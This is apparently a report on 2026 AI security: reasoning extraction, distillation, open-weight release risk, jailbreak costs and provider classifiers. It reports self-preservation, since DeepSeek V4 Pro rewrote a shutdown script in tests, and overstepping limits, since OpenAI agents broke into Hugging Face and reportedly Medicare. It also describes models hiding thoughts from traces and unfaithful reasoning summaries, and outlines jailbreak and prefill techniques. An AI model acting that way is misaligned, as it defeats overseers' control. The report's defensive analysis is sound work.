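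Panfilov and colleagues also found that when they started the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a short piece of recovered Claude Opus 4.8 reasoning, K3's visible answers became more like Claude's, and in some cases almost identical. This could mean that K3 had learned from Claude's outputs, but it could also partly reflect the tendency of any language model to continue in the style it is given. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and it concerns Anthropic's model, so it does little to support OpenAI's accusation.

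OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability, and it shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum. The August paper supports the claim about other companies' models. For most of the summer, the three companies that had done the most to hide their models' reasoning were giving customers a form of it that a determined outsider could read.

### Approximating reasoning without the blocks

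Even if a provider secured every block of reasoning, customers would still receive answers and summaries, which someone copying the model can use to reconstruct approximate reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to write out detailed reasoning from a closed model's answer and summary, a technique called trace inversion. Open-weight models make it practical because anyone can collect their full traces and use them as examples of the reasoning behind an answer.

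Zhang and colleagues sent 10,000 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which did not return its real reasoning in readable form. They expanded its responses into invented reasoning and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the result. It scored 76.0% on MATH-500, compared with 68.4% when they trained it on answers alone.

Trace inversion produces reasoning that could have led to the answer, but it doesn't reveal the reasoning the original model used. Its output is enough for training a student model but useless for finding out why an agent deleted a file. It also can't recover a password that the summary leaves out.

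The technique therefore weakens the case for hiding reasoning to prevent distillation more than the case for hiding it to protect secrets. Javaheri and colleagues prefer to look for copying across large batches of requests, and OpenAI's experience in July supports this approach, since no single account had sent enough requests to attract attention.

### How providers have responded

The obvious fix is to include more context in d, the information that must match before a block will open. Panfilov and colleagues recommend tying each block to its user and conversation, and making models reject blocks from other versions. They also suggest that providers watch for the same block appearing in unrelated sessions, and cancel blocks that someone seems to be misusing. The table lists the main options.

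| Fix | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the block to a model | Giving a strong model's reasoning to a weaker one | Reasoning is lost when a customer switches to a cheaper model |
| Tie it to the conversation | Using it with a different or edited history | Developers can't freely edit earlier messages |
| Tie it to an account | Opening blocks found in strangers' logs | People can't continue a shared session with its reasoning intact |
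| Store reasoning on the server | Collecting the blocks at all | More storage and a more complicated service |
| Train models not to repeat reasoning | Direct requests for it | The training may fail against new wording |
| Filter the model's output | Reasoning copied into visible text | The filter may stop some legitimate answers |

Anthropic has adopted the first two. Its newer models check every returned block, as Claude Platform Docs' *Preserved thinking* explains. Each model can read its own blocks and those of a fixed set of other models. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from earlier Claude models, but they can't read its reasoning. A customer who moves to a stronger model therefore keeps the earlier reasoning, while an attacker can't pass the stronger model's reasoning to a weaker one.

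The second check covers everything the customer sent before the block: the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages. If any of it has changed, the API rejects the request or drops the reasoning, whichever the customer has chosen. But Anthropic enforces this check by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026. Customers with older accounts have to turn it on, and some models don't run it. The check on which model can read a block applies to everyone.

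Anthropic probably made this exception because the check can break working software. Many programs update the date in the system prompt, shorten old search results to save money, or add a tool halfway through a task. These harmless changes invalidate any reasoning that comes after the altered text. Developers testing on an older account may also miss errors that customers with newer accounts see. Anthropic advises everyone to add new messages at the end and leave everything earlier unchanged.

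Tying blocks to a conversation gives less protection to people who publish complete logs, because anyone who downloads the whole session also gets its unchanged history. Tying them to an account would solve that problem, but people could then no longer share sessions for colleagues to continue. Storing reasoning on the server would protect both groups better, but it would not suit customers who require the provider to keep none of their data.

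No form of encryption can fully hide a model's reasoning on its own. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, so anyone talking to the model can try to persuade it to repeat what it has read. Panfilov and colleagues therefore say that encrypted reasoning is only "semi-hidden" unless the model can resist every such attempt.

OpenAI has added defences against those attempts. O’Shei reports that classifiers now check what a model sends to outside tools, because a model could put its reasoning there instead of in its answer. OpenAI's API also drops reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) adds that OpenAI trained its models against extraction attacks and has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

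日本時事新聞 and O'Shei both report that attempts to extract reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time on average with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei specifies that these figures concern reasoning from earlier prompts. Attackers can also ask a model to reveal its reasoning for the current request. DoNews reports that this succeeded 22.9% of the time before the changes and 0.9% after them, in tests with six attack models. The DoNews figures are less certain because an AI model wrote the brief.

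If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have needed about two attempts per success at 54.0% and would now need 500 at 0.2%. For reasoning about the current request, the number would rise from about four to 111. Extraction would cost far more, and the additional failed attempts would give OpenAI more chances to spot the attacker. Reasoning about the current request is now the easier target, which makes sense because tying blocks to their context doesn't protect it.

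GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after OpenAI had blocked the attack from the August paper. OpenAI's own testers apparently still had methods that worked 54.0% of the time, although they may have tested the model without some of the protections around it. The 0.2% measures how well the new defences stop the attacks OpenAI tried. Xint's success against the August fix is a reason to expect that someone will find a working attack that OpenAI didn't try.

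Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. A campaign that would otherwise have collected 16 million exchanges, as many as Anthropic reported in February, would still get 1.6 million after a 90% reduction but only 160,000 after a 99% reduction. Griot and colleagues trained their student models on about 283,000 traces from each teacher, so 1.6 million would be plenty for useful training and even 160,000 might be enough.

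A provider also can't count copying that it fails to detect. Anthropic may be able to estimate the total amount of copying from the accounts it has identified, but if distillers found a new way to hide, its defences would look more successful than they were.

### What customers lose

Customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens but can't check what they bought. In the August study, the recovered text was usually about as long as the providers' bills implied, which suggests the bills weren't badly wrong. The attack used to recover the text no longer works, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

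They also can't remove private details from the encrypted blocks they store. A company that finds a customer's address in an ordinary log can delete the address and keep the rest. With an encrypted block, it can only delete the whole thing, and an agent continuing the task then lacks its earlier reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues sensibly recommend deleting every block before publishing a session in which the agent had access to anything private, though people using the published session then can't resume the work exactly where it stopped.

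Because the companies probably use one key for everyone, a stolen key could expose many customers at once. Matthew Green points out that this may matter most to customers who have opted out of data retention. They hold the only copy of their conversations, including reasoning encrypted with the provider's key. Anyone who obtained both the key and a customer's old logs could read that reasoning, however well the provider checked the blocks sent back to it.

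Customers who want to know what an agent was thinking have to rely on the summary of its reasoning, and the August study casts doubt on some of these summaries. In one example, the summary said that Claude Opus 4.8 had methodically solved a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination using the law of cosines. The recovered reasoning shows that the model first recognised the problem and stated the correct answer, and only then tried to derive it.

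Panfilov and colleagues report finding a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but give no rate. Some of the GPT reasoning they recovered was hard to read, with clipped phrases and missing words. Summarizing such text in fluent prose can make the model's thinking seem clearer than it was. In those cases, the full trace might not help an ordinary customer much either, but it would at least show them that something was unclear.

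The same study gives a safety argument for hiding reasoning. If only the developer reads the raw reasoning, it has less need to train the model not to write anything harmful or embarrassing there. A model trained that way might learn to keep such thoughts out of the trace while still acting on them, and the developer would lose one of its best ways to catch misbehaviour.

That argument supports hiding traces from the public, but it is a weaker reason to keep customers from seeing the reasoning from their own tasks. Panfilov and colleagues think that, commercial concerns aside, letting users read unedited reasoning would be safer because many more people would be looking for problems. They suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older models. Someone copying a model gains less from it once better ones exist, while businesses often keep using older models for years and still need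 to supervise them.

A provider could also delete the reasoning after each turn, so that neither it nor the customer has anything to protect. Several providers already support this, and it would keep secrets from building up in old logs. However, it would not help anyone audit an agent, and a model on a long task would have to redo any reasoning it had not included in its answers.

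## How much risk an open release adds

Attackers can cheaply remove refusals from nearly any open-weight model, so a developer deciding whether to publish one should assume that attackers will be able to use everything the model can do. The added risk is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much of that help attackers could already get from a search engine, an older open model or a jailbroken chatbot.

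### Comparing a release with the attacker's alternatives

Marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do, can be written as a formula. For one attacker, let p be the chance of success with the new model and q the chance with the best alternative already available. The release adds

max(0, p − q) × H,

where H is the harm a success would cause. The total is the sum over everyone who might try.

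Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of carrying out some attack with a new open model, and a 2% chance with a search engine alone. A more capable closed model would give the novice a 12% chance, but its provider bans half of such users before they finish, which lowers the chance to 6%. An older open model would give a 9% chance.

| What the novice already has | Best chance without the new model | What the release adds |
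|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 2% | 8 points |
| A search engine and the closed service | 6% | 4 points |
| Both of those and an older open model | 9% | 1 point |

The new model is equally capable in every row, but the figure in the middle row also depends on another company's guardrails. If the closed service caught every such user, the open release would add 8 points again. Poor guardrails on closed services therefore make open releases look safer.

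The added risk also depends on the attacker. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from the newsletter mtslive, argues that an amateur would be much more dangerous with Mythos, Anthropic's restricted hacking model, than with the open-weight GLM-5.2. A hostile state with hundreds of its own hacking experts would gain much less from using Mythos instead of GLM-5.2.

The added risk also depends on how soon others will release comparable models. If another developer is going to publish an equally capable model in four months, a release today gives attackers only a four-month head start. Like Transformer, OpenAI saw that small steps can add up, and in its study of gpt-oss it advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

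### What OpenAI's test of gpt-oss measured

That August 2025 study assumed an attacker with strong machine-learning skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss-120b but not build a similar model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, they trained the model to answer questions with the help of a web browser. Some questions required finding errors that they had used OpenAI's o3 to insert into laboratory protocols, because the model lagged furthest behind human experts at debugging. The retrained model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused, but it still fell short of the experts at debugging. It scored one point above o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and below o3 on OpenAI's three other biology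 tests. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles from competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, no model succeeded without hints. The model failed mostly because it mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking skill.

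According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level of concern. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat.

The study measured marginal risk better in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, it compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. In cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model. That comparison shows how capable gpt-oss was, but not how much it added to what hackers could already do with open models.

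Even the biology comparison was uneven, because OpenAI retrained only its own model for misuse. A rival given the same treatment might have scored higher, which would mean gpt-oss added less risk than the study suggests. The study could also have missed some danger, because the training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the researchers did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins, so they can't show whether a novice would succeed in a real laboratory.

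OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction. Halving the material evidently achieves much less than the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested, which removed nearly all of it.

The cybersecurity result is now the most out of date. Poor planning and clumsy tool use held gpt-oss back, and developers have since made great progress on both. OpenAI's researchers had written that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level, and that safe releases would then need new methods.

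### How far open models trail closed ones

In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI estimates that the network would take a human expert about 20 hours. It treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and they contain no defenders. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't adapt its setup to them.

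The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar conclusions in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which put the model about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall. The table gives some of the scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploiting known browser flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
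| CTF Archive (difficult hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models on science questions, where every model scored close to full marks, but it was far behind on software that takes a long time to write. Choosing an easy test can therefore make the gap look small.

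GLM-5.3 followed in August. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on figures from its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). In those figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5. It completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

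That ExploitBench score is more than twice what CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 and close to what it measured for Mythos Preview, although differences in how the two organisations ran the test may explain part of this. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. By these measures, a model that anyone can download caught up with it in about five months, while Anthropic's newer model moved ahead again.

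AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic had used it that way by giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The vulnerabilities still have to be fixed, though, and four or five months is little time to repair equipment that its owners rarely update.

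The evidence is similar outside cybersecurity. *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a summary of an article in that magazine, reports that in October the eight highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed, but open models were only a few months behind.

### How hard the closed alternatives are to jailbreak

CAISI tested the closed models' abilities with guardrails switched off, so the scores don't show what an ordinary customer can get from those models. The strength of the guardrails matters as much as the model's ability to an attacker choosing between an open model and a closed service.

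In their May 2026 test, Struppek and colleagues tried three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and each succeeded on 98% to 100% of harmful requests in every field. Two were prefilling and the recycled public jailbreak. The third, which gave the user a made-up identity with special authorisation, took about 45 minutes to develop and worked on 99.6% of requests.

FAR.AI, the institute behind that test, examined four closed models in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) rates each model by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components, recombined them automatically and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts.

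| Closed model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every field tested, $24 for cybersecurity alone |

The May study reported success rates and the July study reported costs, so their results can't be compared exactly. Still, the reused DeepSeek jailbreak easily meets the leaderboard's definition of universal, and an attacker needed only about 15 minutes to use it. DeepSeek was much closer to Grok than to Claude in how hard it was to jailbreak.

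The $14,000 figure is also not guaranteed, because it applies to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. On some models, people with jailbreaking expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

If an attacker can jailbreak a closed model like Grok 4.5 for $58, an open model of similar ability gives little extra help to someone who wants a few dangerous answers. That can change quickly, because Grok's developer can block the attack for every user at once, while the open model will still be available.

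CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are more mixed than FAR.AI's for DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI points out that these results describe the easiest kind of misuse, because anyone who runs the model can abliterate it.

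A jailbreak that works for one answer may fail over a long operation. As mtslive argues, a user might trick Claude Fable 5 into answering a single forbidden question, but would find it much harder to go unnoticed during a 32-step network takeover that uses 100 million tokens. Open weights probably add the most risk for long autonomous attacks like this, because the provider of a closed service has many chances to interrupt them, while nobody monitors a model running on the attacker's own machine.

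### What people have done with open models

The most serious suspected case so far is in South Korea. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that intruders broke into at least seven financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. Officials believe the intruders used Artex AI, a Chinese program that tests computer systems for weaknesses. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports about 25,000 affected customers at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. Investigators found traces of the tool but had not identified the attacker a week after the breaches became public.

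Smalley's article doesn't name the language model behind the tool. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) say it was a DeepSeek model, citing public reports. If they are right but the attacker used DeepSeek's paid API, publishing the weights made no difference to the attack. No one knows how many of the banks the attacker could have broken into with older tools.

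The rest of the evidence on open models is weaker. Nine days after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Those discussions show interest, but not a successful attack. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicted an underground market in hosted open models, like those for malware and stolen passwords. Companies already sell access to abliterated models openly, though their customers aren't necessarily criminals.

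Blanco reports a contrary observation by Nathan Lambert. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a month is a short time and people who run a model themselves leave no records with a provider. OpenAI uncovered the July distillation campaign by comparing thousands of accounts, and nobody can do that for GLM-5.3.

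Some of the best-documented AI break-ins of 2026 involved a closed developer's systems. OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Smalley reports that Australian officials also blamed OpenAI agents for a breach of the national Medicare database, which holds data on most Australians. In these cases OpenAI lost control of its own agents; customers weren't misusing a model. A count of AI-related hacks would include such cases, so it would be a poor measure of the risk that open weights add.

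Public evidence about open models in biology comes mainly from tests of what they can do. FAR.AI says that people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosives, but it does not distinguish open models from closed ones.

### What a release gives everyone else

The benefits of a release also depend on the alternatives. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers. These include an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb could presumably have bought a similar assistant from a closed provider, but open weights gave it a lower price and more control.

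The savings can be large. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A security tester or an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude attempt, though it would get less far each time.

In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) names data privacy and control as the other main attractions of open-weight models, and adds that many organisations neglect the risks that come with them. AISI also needs open weights for some of its safety research.

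Defenders benefit too, although people disagree about how much. *when guardrails go wrong*, an essay published by deeplearning.ai, calls the attack on Hugging Face a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. Axios reported that the security company Graphistry recommended GLM-5.2 for work that needs a model close to the best available. Saxe considers the release an emergency, but also complains that restrictions on Mythos keep defenders from using the strongest model while attackers freely use one almost as good. The title of Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes the related point that withholding a closed model protects much less once comparable open models exist.

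That argument applies only to models that attackers can already download. It doesn't justify publishing a much more capable one, because attackers can use it the same day, while defenders need time to install repairs. Z.ai accepted some of this reasoning. It trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company then held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no end date. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for months, much longer than Z.ai's two weeks, and abliteration would remove the safeguards Z.ai added in that time.

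### How the law treats open weights

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models. Their developers must give regulators and companies that build on the model documentation of how it works, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, doesn't have to supply the documentation but still has the other two duties.

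That exemption doesn't apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model, open or closed, has to test it against attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These rules apply to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based.

The threshold is a rough guide to danger. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

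C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, the model from which it built R1, gives 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, but the automatic test would have missed the base of one of the most influential open reasoning models. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build more dangerous models below the line.

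The Act's rules for models also barely affect people who modify them. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation, and abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that.

The United States has no comparable law for open weights. In 2024, the NTIA advised the government to monitor them and gather evidence, but not to restrict them at that time. More recent proposals in Congress single out Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would encourage people to use American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

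The two House committees published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone network equipment. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. They cite Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. Bot Mutiny found no accusation that any of the three broke the law.

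The committees recommend building competitive American open models, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats and punishing illicit distillation. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

### Country of origin and the actual exposures

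A model's origin matters to a company that uses it. The committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and a company has to trust whoever trained the model not to have built in such behaviour. They also worry that Chinese developers will change their licences or withhold future models once customers depend on them. Airbnb's American servers protect its customers' data from a foreign host but don't solve either problem.

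A model's country of origin matters much less when the attacker is using the model. In FAR.AI's February tests of prefilling, in which researchers write the start of the model's answer, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were about as vulnerable as the Chinese models. The same methods remove refusals from Gemma and Qwen. Keeping DeepSeek out of American government offices would not have stopped anyone from using it to attack a Korean bank.

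The Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell it. That may delay the company's next model, but people can still download GLM-5.3.

Some of the committees' ideas would help with any model. An inventory of what an organisation runs could expose a tampered chat template or a swapped model if it recorded the exact files and someone compared them with the developer's originals. A list of model names and countries would not be enough, because the template that Fogel and colleagues altered could just as easily have come with an American model, and the copy that replaced Prime Intellect's DeepSeek model had the same name and origin as the original.

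The EU's rules address misuse more directly because they require developers of powerful models to test them, whatever the developer's nationality. But they include nothing specific about retraining a model for misuse as a test before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The American proposal to build better open models would reduce companies' dependence on China, but it would also give attackers more strong models to download. Those models would need the same tests before release as any others.

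## Deployment practices that reduce exposure

An API provider controls every step between a customer's request and the model's answer, so it has more ways to prevent misuse than anyone else. Hosts of open-weight models can use most of the same methods, although customers they block can run the weights elsewhere. Organisations that run their own copy mainly need to protect themselves and their users, for example from tampered files. Developers who publish weights have to take precautions before anyone downloads them.

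### API providers

An input classifier checks the request before the model responds and can stop an openly dangerous one using little compute. But many requests are ambiguous, and an attacker can disguise a request or split it into parts that look harmless. An output classifier checks the model's answer, which is easier to judge than the request, especially if the classifier sees both. If it runs while the answer is appearing on screen, though, the user may see part of a dangerous answer before the classifier stops it.

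Providers should check a model's reasoning separately from its answer. In FAR.AI's prefill tests, some DeepSeek and Kimi models wrote out dangerous instructions in their reasoning and then refused, so a classifier that read only their answers would have missed the instructions. Providers that show reasoning traces have to filter them as strictly as answers, but those that hide them can be more lenient, since a model may need to think about why a request is dangerous in order to refuse it.

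Anthropic has tested such checks in its Constitutional Classifiers. It trained one classifier for inputs and one for outputs, using artificial examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to the summary in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, the first version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing.

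The newer version starts with a linear probe, which reads the model's internal activity. If h is the list of numbers inside the model at some point in the text, the probe calculates

score = w · h + b,

where w and b are fixed numbers learned from examples. The model has already computed h in order to write its answer, so the score costs almost nothing. Only exchanges with a suspicious score go on to a more thorough check, which reads the request and the reply together. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to computing costs. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 in a million. The first version's increase would have meant about 3,800 extra refusals in a million requests, although the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

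A low rate of false alarms does not by itself show that a classifier works, because a classifier that never blocks anything has none. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore compared how many attacks got through when each classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The best probe did better than a very small separate classifier and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining probes with separate classifiers stopped more attacks and used less compute.

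Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement with two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a larger model decides those in between. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the larger model, which raises the cost. The researchers also tried to reduce false alarms on "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. All such systems are vulnerable to attacks that the probe classifies as harmless, because those attacks never reach the better classifier.

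OpenAI makes a similar trade-off. According to *Exstill*, it uses small classifiers to select what its slower Safety Reasoner assesses, and sometimes runs the assessment in the background so that customers don't have to wait. A background check may finish too late to stop the first harmful answer, but OpenAI can still close the account based on the result. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of computing.

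Account checks help because attackers rarely stop after one refusal. A provider can verify customers' identities, limit how fast new accounts send requests and close accounts that keep triggering the classifiers. Honest customers lose some privacy, and people without the right documents or payment card may lose access. Checking accounts one at a time would also have missed the July distillation campaign against OpenAI. Panfilov and colleagues suggest watching for reused reasoning blocks and flagging accounts that cause unusually many decryption errors.

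A provider that has withdrawn prefilling and tied its reasoning blocks to their conversations still has to decide whether to return token probabilities. Attackers can use these to measure their progress. A refusal looks the same whether the model was certain or nearly complied, but a rise in the probability of an agreeable first word shows that the last change to the prompt helped. In *Jailbreaking leading safety-aligned LLMs with simple adaptive attacks* (2025), Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues changed text at random and kept whatever raised that probability. The Claude models they tested didn't return probabilities, but they jailbroke those models in other ways, including prefilling.

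Withholding token probabilities makes automated searches for jailbreaks harder but doesn't strengthen the model's refusals. It also inconveniences developers who use the probabilities to gauge a model's confidence, for instance when it classifies documents. A provider could return them only to vetted customers.

### Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Figures from Anthropic and Google describe guardrails on closed models. The best recent evidence about an open-weight model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in late November 2026. DeepSeek paid Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test the version of V4 Pro released on 13 August. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and it didn't depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the findings, which DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto.

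The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured dangerous abilities, 13 measured how readily the model behaved harmfully, and 7 measured its resistance to attack. Concordia compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested the model as a black box through an API, with additional guardrails in some tests but not others.

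Without attacks, the August version was much safer than the April one. But when Concordia used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, the August version's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Subtracting one range from the other wouldn't show how much protection was left, because the largest fall and the largest gain may be for different risks. With guardrails, the model did as well as or better than the comparable open-weight models. The gain of at least 18 points for every kind of risk is a strong reason for anyone serving the model to add them.

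The model was less capable than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested: hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't independently carry out a complete attack on a live target. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work. It was worse than its predecessor at hiding attempts to manipulate people and more reluctant to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly less reluctant than the other models.

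The most widely reported result came from a test in which the model's working environment contained a script that would shut it down. The model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. This result is harder to interpret than the jailbreak scores because the model may behave differently when it believes that the shutdown is real. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports that the model showed signs of recognising a test in 80% of the unguarded runs, and Concordia advises caution.

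DeepSeek's payment is a reason for some suspicion, but the terms Concordia describes are good and the results were unflattering. The black-box design is a bigger limitation, because Concordia attacked the model only in ways an API customer could. Someone with the weights can also retrain or abliterate it, so the results probably understate what a determined attacker could get from a downloaded copy.

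Vetted access lets outsiders run such deeper tests on closed models without giving everyone the same powers. A provider can offer approved researchers raw reasoning, token probabilities or a version without guardrails, as OpenAI did in part for the UK AI Security Institute. The provider has to pay staff to support the testers and accept the risk that the testers' credentials are stolen. It also chooses who gets access, which gives testers a reason not to offend it. Agreed standards for testers would help. In 2026 the European AI Office selected 20 organisations, including Concordia, for a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have.

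Outside testing is spreading among Chinese developers. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that Tencent worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release. By contrast, Concordia's report came out more than three months after DeepSeek released V4 Pro, too late to affect the release decision.

### Hosts of open-weight models

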